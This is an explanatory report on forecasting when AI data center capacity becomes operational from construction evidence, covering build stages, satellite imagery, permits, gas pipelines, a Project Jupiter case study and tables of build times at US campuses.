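# Forecasting when AI compute comes online from construction-stage evidence

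## What it means for AI compute to come online

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars and can need as much electricity as a mid-sized city. A company that has bought the chips cannot use them until it has a finished building with enough power and cooling. The date when the building is ready therefore matters to AI developers and their rivals, investors, the utilities that must supply the electricity, and anyone estimating how much computing will be available for the next generation of models.

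Companies announce dates for when AI compute will come online, but the dates are often loose and sometimes change. Much of the construction is visible and leaves public documents, so outsiders who follow it can make their own estimates. The best-known public attempt comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization whose database covered 96 sites in late 2026. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that those sites hold 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity may therefore be at sites that the most open tracker does not cover.

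### The order of a build

Data center projects pass through much the same steps everywhere in the United States. The table gives them in their usual order.

| Step | What happens | Who can see it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | The developer buys or leases a site and reserves grid capacity, or orders its own generators | The utility and the seller; the public only through a deed, a filing or an announcement |
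| Permits | Local authorities review the plans for buildings, water and air pollution | Anyone, where the local government puts its files online |
| Land clearing | Crews strip and level the ground | Anyone, in free satellite images |
| Shell | The structure, walls and roof go up | Anyone, in free satellite images |
| Fit-out | Crews install power, cooling, racks and networking | Buyers of sharper images, for the outdoor equipment only |
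| Energization | The building receives live power and permission to draw it | The utility and the grid operator |
| Chip installation | Technicians put the servers into the racks | Suppliers and the customer |
| Commissioning | Engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment | Almost nobody |
| Customer use | The customer starts running work on the chips | The customer, and the public if somebody announces it |

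In practice the steps overlap. Technicians may fill one hall with servers while electricians are still wiring the next, and a developer who builds on-site power, such as gas turbines, can energize a building long before the grid connection is ready. Commissioning also happens in stages. Engineers test the cooling before the chips are installed, then test the chips.

Until the roof closes, outsiders can follow the work using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. After that, they can see only the equipment that stands outdoors, which includes chillers (the large cooling units beside or on top of the building), backup generators and the substation. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the resolution needed to identify this equipment at about 50 centimeters per pixel. Ordinary satellite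 photographs don't show chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz objected to the whole approach on these grounds in late 2024, arguing that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to extract from images. FAS agrees about the chips but replies that images still provide an independent check on construction progress. Images are good enough to date the shell and the cooling equipment, but for the last four rows of the table, forecasters have to rely on documents, company statements and rules of thumb, such as the 150 days that Epoch AI allows by default between a finished roof and first operation.

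Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to judge whether a building is running. At one Texas campus, its analysts noticed fewer parked cars beside two finished-looking buildings than beside the two already in use, and suspected that the newer buildings were still ramping up.

### Several events under one word

"Online" can refer to at least five different events. A developer may mean handover, when the tenant takes possession of a completed building, which may have working power and cooling or be little more than a shell, depending on the lease. A utility is more likely to mean energization. A grid analyst may mean first load, when the site begins to draw a measurable amount of electricity, even if only to test pumps and fans. For the AI company renting the building, what matters is when its chips are installed, powered and usable, which is what "operational" means here. In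 a press release about a large campus, "online" may mean full capacity, with every planned building in use.

Months or years can separate these events. Shackelford County, Texas, is one of the sites of the Stargate project that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are building. The developer, Vantage, gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the first building, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists a projected completion for the site in the fourth quarter of 2028. The two dates are compatible because they mark different events. Vantage's date is for handing one building over to the tenant, as Epoch AI points out in a note, and the 2028 date is for completing a campus of ten. Neither source gives the date an AI developer would most want, which is when the first building's chips can do useful work. That date lies somewhere between the two.

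Epoch AI dates a site's "first operational" milestone from the first indication of live electrical load or operation, which is a weaker condition than having chips a customer can use. Analysts often infer the load from documents, or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place, without anyone having observed it. Some companies count a site as operational from the day it draws power and others from the day its first computing cluster runs, so comparing two companies' announced dates can be misleading even if neither has missed a deadline.

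### One campus, many dates

The Shackelford example also shows that a campus does not have one opening date, since developers open these sites building by building. They do so because crews repeat the same design along a row, finishing one building while they pour foundations for another, and because power tends to arrive in blocks, as each substation or group of turbines is ready. Waiting for the whole campus would also leave expensive hardware idle. Epoch AI estimates that a single building at Stargate's most advanced site, in Abilene, Texas, holds about $2.7 billion of computing hardware.

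The stages can be far apart. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Fairwater, Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, would be operational in March 2026 and the full campus eighteen months later, in September 2027. For Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, it forecast January 2028 for the first phase but gave no completion date because the evidence did not support one. Epoch AI also observed that companies do not always specify these stages when they announce a project, so readers can mistake the first date they see for the date when the full announced capacity will be operational.

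What a forecaster has to estimate, then, is a staircase: capacity on one axis, time on the other, and a step up each time a building opens. If building *i* adds capacity *cᵢ* on date *Tᵢ*, the capacity of the campus at time *t* is

C(t) = the sum of *cᵢ* over all buildings with *Tᵢ* ≤ *t*.

A problem inside one building delays only that building's capacity, but a late substation or gas plant that feeds the entire site delays all the capacity that depends on it. A site's planned full capacity can also change. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then, as Epoch AI reported in April 2026, moved that expansion elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same builder. Anyone forecasting when Abilene will reach full capacity therefore has to state which plan they are assuming.

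### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Builders usually measure the capacity added at each step in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of electrical power. They may mean either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the capacity available to the servers, networking and storage alone. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads, and is typically 20 to 50% higher, according to Epoch AI. Where it has no better evidence, Epoch AI estimates total facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run efficient buildings, and by 1.4 for others. IT power and total facility power both describe what a site could draw at its peak. Epoch AI puts average consumption at typically 60 to 80% of capacity, so a meter reading below the stated capacity does not by itself mean that a building is unfinished.

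A site's power capacity is a poor measure of how much computing it can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Forecasters measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips (from 2022) that would match the peak performance of the site's chips in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 peaks at about 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that two buildings at Abilene have 206 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.4 to account for cooling and other overhead gives 288 MW of total facility power. The chips inside have a combined peak of 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and dividing that by the peak for one H100 gives 254,674 H100 equivalents (H100e). The buildings hold only about 100,000 chips, which are from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation and are each worth about two and a half H100s. The six digits in the H100e figure come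 from the division and overstate its precision. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The date a site reaches a given capacity can depend on whether capacity means IT power or total facility power. Epoch AI put Abilene at 824 MW of IT power by late 2026, which is consistent with all eight planned buildings. At the same ratio of 1.4, that is about 1.15 GW of total facility power. Abilene has therefore reached a gigawatt of facility power, but it will not reach a gigawatt of IT power under the eight-building plan. Shackelford County has the same ambiguity, since Vantage advertises 1.4 GW of IT power and Epoch AI converts this to about 2 GW for the facility.

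### Why outsiders have to infer the dates

Much of this inference is unnecessary for power plants, because the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, tracks planned generators through a monthly survey, Form EIA-860M. According to EIA (2025), the form collects the status of proposed generators due to begin commercial operation within the next 12 months, and a longer annual form covers up to ten years ahead. The agency publishes the results in its *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026), which covers plants of one megawatt and up. Anyone can look up the start dates owners expected in an old edition and count how many units started on time. Data centers have had no equivalent, although one campus can draw as much power as a large plant produces.

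Company announcements are a poor substitute for direct evidence of construction progress. FAS compared announcements with satellite images at two sites, a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between the announced progress and the activity on the ground. The study covered only two sites, and its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the comparison is a reason not to rely on announcements alone, but it doesn't reliably show how inaccurate they are.

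Limited federal reporting on data centers' electricity use began in 2026. In March, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centers. In an April letter, EIA said the pilots would help it learn which questions would work in a mandatory survey. On November 27, the agency proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for every data center designed for at least one megawatt of IT power. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects about 1,400 respondents and plans to run the survey in 2027, but has not said whether answering will be compulsory. The proposal is open for comment until January 26, 2027.

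EIA's data would be of limited use to forecasters because EIA would collect figures for the preceding year and, as Voltgrid News notes, publish them only in aggregate. A national total for last year's electricity use is a useful check on the sum of forecasters' estimates, but it doesn't give an opening date for any site.

Other proposals come closer. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes a then newly introduced House bill from Representative Eugene Vindman that would have EIA publish information on both proposed and existing data centers, with fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that fail to report. In July, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, proposed a registry of large electricity users (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). In October the Energy Department went further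 and urged continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or cancelled (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). That would nearly provide the record forecasters lack. A Taiwanese outlet has since reported, second-hand, that federal regulators approved a registry for users of 50 MW or more (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). Even if that is right, a registry that utilities fill in for grid operators would not necessarily be public.

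### Who makes the forecasts

A few organizations make most of the inferences about when AI compute comes online. According to the documentation for Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) database, anyone can download and reuse the data with credit. Epoch AI also publishes its methods, so a reader who doubts a date can check the image or permit behind it.

The others mostly sell what they find. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, sells companies a model that also draws on satellite images. SynMax, which sells satellite-based data to the energy industry, publishes summary figures such as the median time for a project to come online. Sightline Climate sells market research on energy and climate technology, including the pipeline of data center projects. Cleanview sells a tracker of power plants and data centers under development. Outsiders generally see these firms' headline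 numbers but not the records for each site. They can check the totals against later events, but can seldom find out which sites caused an error.

Unlike all of these, ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, operates the grid that serves most of Texas, so developers and utilities must send it their connection requests. It can later compare the promised loads with the electricity customers actually draw.

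## Permits and filings: the first dates on record

Permits and other filings give dates for a project before any construction is visible from above. A developer needs local approval for its buildings and a permit for any equipment that pollutes the air. If it plans to generate power from gas, it usually needs a pipeline too. Epoch AI counts permits among the most reliable sources on what a company plans to build, and applications often include blueprints, an address and the number of buildings.

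The documents can be hard to find because some local governments publish only scanned pages and developers may file under unfamiliar names. At Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus where Oracle will host computing for OpenAI, Acoma applied for the first air permits, Yucca Growth Infrastructure is seeking the current one, and Green Chile Ventures signed the gas contract.

A filing may contain the date of a decision, such as the day a county approved a site plan, and that date is a fact. It may also contain the developer's own start or completion date, which is only a forecast, and the developer may have reasons to be optimistic.

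### Local approvals and building permits

Zoning and site-plan approvals tend to come first. A rezoning allows a data center on land reserved for other uses, and a site plan fixes where the buildings and equipment will go. Both can precede operation by years. They show that a developer is allowed to build but give little idea of when it will. A withdrawn application may not mean the project is canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere have no rejection to cite, then refile with a changed design or move to a friendlier county.

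Construction sometimes starts before a project is approved. Cloudburst, a new developer, announced a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, in February 2025 and promised the first 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026. It broke ground in November 2025, five months before the county approved the project in April 2026. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a project has its approvals because the land has been cleared.

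Building permits come later and are more useful for timing, since they usually cover particular buildings and may include a planned completion date. In Texas, owners must also register larger building projects with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR), which reviews them for disabled access. The public record includes estimated start and completion dates.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* relies on these records for the ten-building campus in Shackelford County. It takes the TDLR completion date for each building and adds six months for commissioning, installation and other remaining work. The first building has a filed completion date of February 15, 2027, so Epoch AI estimates it will be operational on August 15, 2027. The tenth has a filed date of May 11, 2028, and an estimated operational date of November 11, 2028.

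Other evidence points to an earlier start. Satellite images showed crews roofing the first building in mid-April 2026. If they finished by the end of June, Epoch AI's usual allowance of 150 days from roof to first operation would give late November 2026, almost nine months before the TDLR-based date. In September 2026, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, also from SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI would start operations at the campus "imminently". Definitions may explain part of the gap, because the August 2027 date is for a fully operational building, but they probably don't explain all of it. The builder may have filed cautious dates, in which case adding six months makes the forecast later still.

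At Abilene, by contrast, the filed completion dates were too early. The developer, Crusoe, began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025, and its building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the buildings were still not online in June. Filed completion dates can therefore be too early or too late, and a forecaster needs images of the building to tell which.

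### Air permits

Nearly every data center needs an air permit for its backup diesel generators. An air permit matters much more for timing when the developer plans to generate its own power, because the main generators usually cannot run without one.

How long the permit takes depends largely on the plant's potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would produce if it ran at full output all year. For gas generators, the pollutants that matter are nitrogen oxides (NOx) and carbon monoxide. Holbrook and colleagues describe the federal rules, under which a plant that could emit 250 tons of either in a year generally has to go through a major-source review. The developer must fit the best available pollution controls, model the effect on local air and usually supply a year of monitoring data. The Clean Air Act gives the regulator a year to decide once the application is complete, but there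 are no national figures on how long decisions take. Below the threshold, a developer can apply for a simpler minor-source permit, with at least 30 days for public comment. The threshold is lower in areas that already fail federal air standards, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons of NOx, and Northern Virginia, where it is 100.

Large campuses reach 250 tons quickly. Suppose that gas generators with pollution controls emit 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. A 250 MW plant running all year would emit

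250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g = 219 million grams, or about 241 US tons.

The plant would cross the threshold at about 259 MW, and at one gigawatt it would emit nearly four times the threshold amount. To avoid the longer review, a developer can accept a binding cap on operating hours or fuel, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. The developer can also propose several smaller plants, but this works only if the regulator counts them separately.

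The simplest permits can take less than a month. Texas regulators authorized a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant 26 days after receiving the application, and Crusoe's permit for a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene took six days, according to Cleanview. But SemiAnalysis has warned that an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the fastest states. Because the range is so wide, an average is of little use until the forecaster knows which procedure applies.

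A fast permit is also weak evidence that anyone will build. For a standard permit like the $900 one, the regulator only checks that the proposed equipment fits limits set in advance. The developer may have no tenant, financing, equipment or gas, so Holbrook and colleagues do not take "permitted" to mean that a project will go ahead. Some developers request permits for far more capacity than they can use at first. The pending permit for one campus, Nexus Hubbard, covers 5,230 MW of generation, about seven times what its contracted gas could fuel.

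Generators can also start running before they have an air permit. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former power company site in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply the Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. Mississippi let turbines run there without an air permit for up to 12 months as "temporary" units, and did not approve a permanent 41-turbine plant until March 2026. The exemption now faces a challenge in federal court. Larger plants also need a federal operating permit, known as Title V, but operators can apply for it up to 12 months after commissioning, so the application can help confirm that generators have started but not predict when they will.

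### Tax agreements and gas pipelines

Tax-abatement agreements often appear early, since developers want to know what they will pay before they commit to a site. Epoch AI used one in its research on Crusoe's Goodnight campus. The dates in these agreements are usually contractual, such as the year a tax break begins or a deadline for completing the work. Developers have good reason to negotiate a generous deadline, so it is better to treat the deadline as an outer limit than as an expected opening date. The approval may not be final. Doña Ana County authorized $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Project Jupiter in September 2025, but opponents were still contesting the decision in court nearly a year later, Searchlight New Mexico reported.

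If a site depends on piped gas, the pipeline's in-service date is the earliest date for full power, though developers can sometimes start with trucked gas. Interstate pipelines need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which keeps a public file of each application. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, is planning a 13.2-mile line in Louisiana to fuel the utility plants that will supply Meta's Hyperion campus. The company's schedule allows 19 months between the federal application in July 2026 and first service in February 2028. For a pipeline entirely within Texas, the developer deals mainly with the state's Railroad Commission, so forecasters have to look there instead.

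An existing pipeline near a site is weak evidence that the site will have gas, because other customers may already have reserved the pipeline's capacity. A contract for guaranteed delivery or an application to build a connecting line is better evidence.

### From permit to power

A large data center typically takes more than a year to energize after its developer secures permits, according to Sightline Climate research reported by Latitude Media (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues measure from land purchase and find that delivery can take more than four years. These figures are compatible, since developers can spend years arranging power and approvals for land they already own.

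The table sets five sites beside those figures. The documents differ from site to site, so the intervals do too.

| Site | Permit or filing | Work begins | First operation | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas, first two buildings | Gas-plant air permit, about August 2024 | September 2024 (structure) | About September 2025 | 13 months from permit | Cleanview |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 25 MW | Air permit for on-site power still blocked in mid-2026 | About March 2025 | About October 2025 | 7 months from start of work | Knuhtsen and colleagues; Cleanview |
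| Shackelford County, Texas, first building | TDLR filing with completion in February 2027 | August 2025 (clearing) | August 2027 (estimate) | 24 months from clearing | Epoch AI |
| Cloudburst, Texas, first 50 MW | County approval, April 2026 | November 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 (company target) | 6 to 8 months from approval | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Air-permit applications, November 2025 | Late 2025 (planned) | April or May 2027 (estimated first gas) | 17 to 18 months from application | Knuhtsen and colleagues; Holbrook and colleagues |

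Only Abilene has a completed interval from permit to operation. Its 13 months fit Sightline's figure, but Cleanview considers the two Abilene buildings the fastest construction it has measured, so most large sites should take longer. Small first phases can be quicker. The New Jersey site, which the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius, had its first 25 MW about seven months after work began, presumably on grid power. Even so, Cloudburst's target looks doubtful, because Knuhtsen and colleagues found in June 2026 that crews had not started the shell.

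Because a single document proves little, Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power solution and approved permits. Land counts as secured if the developer has bought it, leased it or signed an exclusivity agreement with the seller. A power solution can be a grid connection or an order for on-site generation. The permits must include construction approvals and, if the site will generate its own power, air permits.

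Some of the conditions are easier to meet than others. An exclusivity agreement may cost little, while buyers of on-site generators now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues also look for orders of other equipment with long delivery times, since those require deposits. A $900 permit would satisfy at most one of the three conditions. The test is a rule of thumb from a firm that sells forecasts, and outsiders cannot check how often projects that pass it eventually open.

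### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a four-building Stargate campus near the Mexican border. Its developers, Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets, plan to generate all its power on site, about 2.45 GW, so it needs both an air permit and gas. Under the original public schedule, construction would start in late 2025 and operations in the fourth quarter of 2026.

On November 17, 2025, Acoma applied to New Mexico's Environment Department to build two gas-fired microgrids, East and West. They had the potential to emit 521 and 388 tons of NOx a year. Acoma proposed operating limits that would keep them to 248.90 and 249.97 tons, just under the major-source threshold. The department objected in December that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. Acoma lowered both to 245 tons, and the department ruled the applications complete in January 2026. The equipment was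 still uncertain, because the choice of turbines in the West application depended on which models were available to buy.

The public sent in more than 7,000 comments. In late March the state's environment secretary, James Kenney, approved a public hearing, and the department postponed its decision from April 22 to July 21, News From The States reported. Acoma withdrew both applications on April 27. The project switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. They would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, about 92% less than the turbines and far below the 250-ton threshold. *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions* (Lopez, 2026) reported Oracle's announcement of the new application in early June. The new design needed a fresh review, with a decision due by November 23.

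It also needed an equally dependable gas supply. In September 2025 the pipeline company Transwestern agreed to have a new line, Green Chile, in service by August 15, 2026. Transwestern applied to FERC under an expedited procedure on January 29, 2026, which left less than seven months to win approval and lay about 17 miles of pipe. The shorter Louisiana line has a 19-month schedule, so the August date was doubtful from the day Transwestern applied.

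On March 20 New Mexico's State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. FERC's staff objected in April that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off, and in mid-May FERC began a full review. Transwestern then said under oath that it had no viable alternative route. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused again in July. On August 14, one day before the contractual deadline, Transwestern gave FERC a new date of February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

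Forecasters drew different conclusions from this record. On June 10 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Eight days later SemiAnalysis (Knuhtsen and colleagues) forecast first power in 2029, citing the lack of a pipeline and the new federal review. By September FERC was moving unusually fast, and SemiAnalysis (Holbrook and colleagues) expected first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. SemiAnalysis had moved its estimate forward by more than a year and a half in under three months, so its 2029 forecast was much less certain than a single year suggested.

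The September estimate puts first gas within Oracle's window, but Oracle needs more than gas at the site to deliver working buildings. The estimate also depended on FERC approving the pipeline within about two months, in time to meet Transwestern's February date. That would have been faster than any comparable certificate on record. None of the 33 comparable projects SemiAnalysis had tracked won approval before the public comment period closed.

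Meanwhile, a dispute over the hearing date held up the air permit. The hearing officer first chose October, but moved the hearing to September after Oracle complained that October left too little time before the November deadline (KANW, 2026). New Energy Economy, an environmental group, then asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the accelerated schedule denied it due process. The court halted the proceedings on August 23, refused on September 1 to let them partly resume, and lifted the stay on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

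More problems followed in October. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) described new modeling in which some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled. Oracle responded with another design change, which it said would cut permitted emissions by about 35% (*Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*). Gentin's *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the company was also considering trucking in gas while it waited for the pipeline. The state's Justice Department was opposing FERC's environmental assessment of the pipeline, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026).

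In early November the developers, who had pushed for speed for months, joined the state in asking to delay the hearing. Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, noted that the buildings already standing on the campus still had no power. A permit by November 23 was very unlikely, because less than three weeks remained and the hearing had not yet been held.

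Those buildings would mislead anyone forecasting from satellite images alone. Adding 150 days to the date of a finished roof works only if power will be ready by then. At a site like Jupiter the earliest opening date is the latest of several:

T = max(building ready, air permit issued, gas delivered).

If each of the three had a 50% chance of being on time, and the delays were independent, the chance that all three would be on time is one in eight. Delays are often related, as when the same opponents fight both the permit and the pipeline, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

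Jupiter still passes the two-of-three test, because its developers have land and Oracle has ordered the fuel cells. Somebody may well finish the campus, as the test predicts, but the lack of the third condition, an approved air permit, is one of the things delaying its opening.

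## From land clearing to finished roof: build times seen from above

Satellite images show how fast buildings went up without the developer's help, though they could not have revealed Project Jupiter's missing permit. FAS distinguishes foundations, steel framing, roofing and cladding (the outer wall panels) as stages between land clearing and the installation of outdoor equipment. Forecasters date these stages at past projects, measure the time between them, and apply the result to sites still under construction.

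### Dating an event from two pictures

Free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 meters across, fine enough to show stripped ground or a large new roof. A new image arrives roughly every three days, according to Epoch AI. Sharper commercial images show equipment and unfinished work around a building, but FAS says they cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so analysts buy them only occasionally. Epoch AI has five for Abilene and two for an Amazon campus in Ridgeland, Mississippi.

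A picture shows the state of a site on one day, so a forecaster never sees the moment when crews finish a roof. If the last picture without the finished roof dates from day *a*, and the first with it from day *b*, the crews finished somewhere in between. Guessing the midpoint limits the error to

(*b* − *a*) / 2.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* is a dated construction log of Amazon's campus in Indiana, which runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. Crews were still working on the roofs of Buildings 17 and 18 on February 9, 2026, and had finished by June 3. Those dates are 114 days apart, so using the midpoint, April 7, as the completion date would be off by at most 57 days. Epoch AI's estimate of when the two buildings began running assumes that the roofs were complete around January 23, which is at least 17 days too early according to the log. The estimate also allows four extra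 months for other unfinished work, which may make up for the error.

More frequent pictures shorten the gap between clear views of a site, but clouds limit the gain. If a satellite passes every three days and clouds independently hide the site on 60% of passes, clear pictures will be 3 / (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 days apart on average. Cloudy days come in spells, so some gaps will be much longer. But even a gap of a few weeks matters little in a two-year build. The large errors come from stages that show up only in the sharper pictures, which are taken occasionally.

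Analysts often date an event to the first picture that shows it, not to the midpoint between that picture and the previous one, so any error makes the date too late. If pictures are frequent at the start of a build and rare at the end, the build looks longer than it was. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* puts land clearing at February 24, 2024, and counts the first four buildings as operational 27 months later, from May 15, 2026, because they looked finished. But the previous entry in the log is from October 4, 2025. If no building was running then, the first could have begun operating at any time between those two entries, 19 to 27 months after land clearing. Epoch AI uses the 27-month figure to project the site's next nine buildings for September 2028, so that date may be several months too late.

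Dated pictures can also be used to check a company's claims. On October 15, 2024, the data center builder Khazna announced that it had broken ground at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and a Sentinel-2 picture from the day before shows disturbed earth within the site's outline. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. The announcement was therefore at least about four months early, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", which FAS says is possible. By then Khazna had also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the later date was only for an initial phase.

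### How long builds take

Epoch AI's late-2025 study of gigawatt-scale US campuses looked at the time from construction start to first operation, and from there to one gigawatt of total facility power. Together, the two stages took an estimated 1 to 3.6 years. These totals were more forecast than measurement, because none of the campuses had reached a gigawatt when Epoch AI published the study. GlobeSt, a real estate news site, reported nearly the same range as the time from construction to operation, which is a shorter interval.

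Epoch AI's later site logs replace some of those forecasts. Besides the two logs above, the table uses Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*. The last column converts IT power to total facility power using Epoch AI's usual multipliers of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene.

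| Campus | Clearing begins | First buildings running | Months between | Years from start to 1 GW, as projected in late 2025 | Years from clearing to 1 GW, on later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
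| Madison, Mississippi | October 2023 | June 2025 | 21 | none given | not reached |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | February 2024 | May 2026 | 27 | 3.6 | not reached |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | 2.9 | not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | none given | not reached |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Building 1) | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | 8.7 | not reached |

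The projections for Ridgeland and Prometheus come from *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus II Reaches 1 GW in Just One Year*, by Mordi. The other figures there match Epoch AI's, but Mordi mistakes the Colossus 2 projection for something already achieved. Prometheus's figure is so high because the count starts in 2017, when Meta began building an ordinary data center there. Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years evidently leaves Prometheus out.

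The median time from clearing to first operation is about 24 months, but some of the eight intervals are better supported than others. At New Carlisle and Madison, Epoch AI inferred that operation began once the roofs had been complete for about five months, so those two intervals are the time from clearing to finished roof plus an assumed delay. The New Carlisle date has some support, because the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were already running in Indiana. Microsoft itself announced the Wisconsin date.

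The start date is also ambiguous. Microsoft's *Mount Pleasant datacenter project update* describes fencing and site preparation at the Wisconsin campus from June 30, 2023, two weeks before clearing starts in Epoch AI's log, and foundation work from November. But Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project* (2025) puts the groundbreaking in January 2024. Counting from the later date, the same building took 27 months instead of 33.

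Sightline Climate gives much shorter typical build times, 12 to 18 months, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Only New Carlisle and Abilene fall in that range. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Sightline covers ordinary data centers as well as giant ones and may count from a later point than land clearing. FAS gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which includes planning. A forecaster who takes a duration from one source and a start date from another can easily be off by six months, even if nothing goes wrong on site.

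The largest sample is in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). SynMax reviewed 138 US projects due online in 2025, totaling 9 GW, or 82% of the capacity the country added that year. It checked weekly images for land clearing, the first structure and the end of construction. Both the median project and the fastest ones came online five months sooner than SynMax's older baseline implied.

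SynMax reports that the median build time fell by five months but doesn't publish the median. Anyone using SynMax's old baseline can subtract five months, but other forecasters can't tell whether their own estimates are too long. The five-month figure also covers only projects that broke ground.

SynMax also found that very large campuses went up as fast as smaller facilities, or faster, whereas older forecasting models had routinely added time for a large site. The finding is plausible, since a large campus can open one building at a time, but hyperscale campuses (the very large kind that the biggest technology companies use) made up 94% of the sample. If that is a share of projects, only about eight smaller ones were left for comparison. The result is a good reason to drop an automatic delay for size, but weak evidence that large sites are faster.

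### What makes a build faster

SynMax credits standardized designs, which engineers don't have to rework for each site, as well as precast concrete and prefabricated power modules. These explanations fit how developers now build, but SynMax has not published a comparison of projects with and without these methods. Repetition also makes a site easier to forecast. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI estimated opening dates for Buildings 12 to 16 from how long neighboring buildings had taken from the same stage.

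Starting with an existing building saves more time than any of this. SemiAnalysis's *xAI's Colossus 2* dates the project from March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis, and says it reached 200 MW six months later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives SemiAnalysis's comparison figure for companies such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI as around 15 months. Much of the difference comes from xAI not having to build the shell. The six months may also end when the cooling was installed rather than when the compute was running. Epoch AI saw enough chillers for 200 MW in early September, but dates the first running cluster to October 19.

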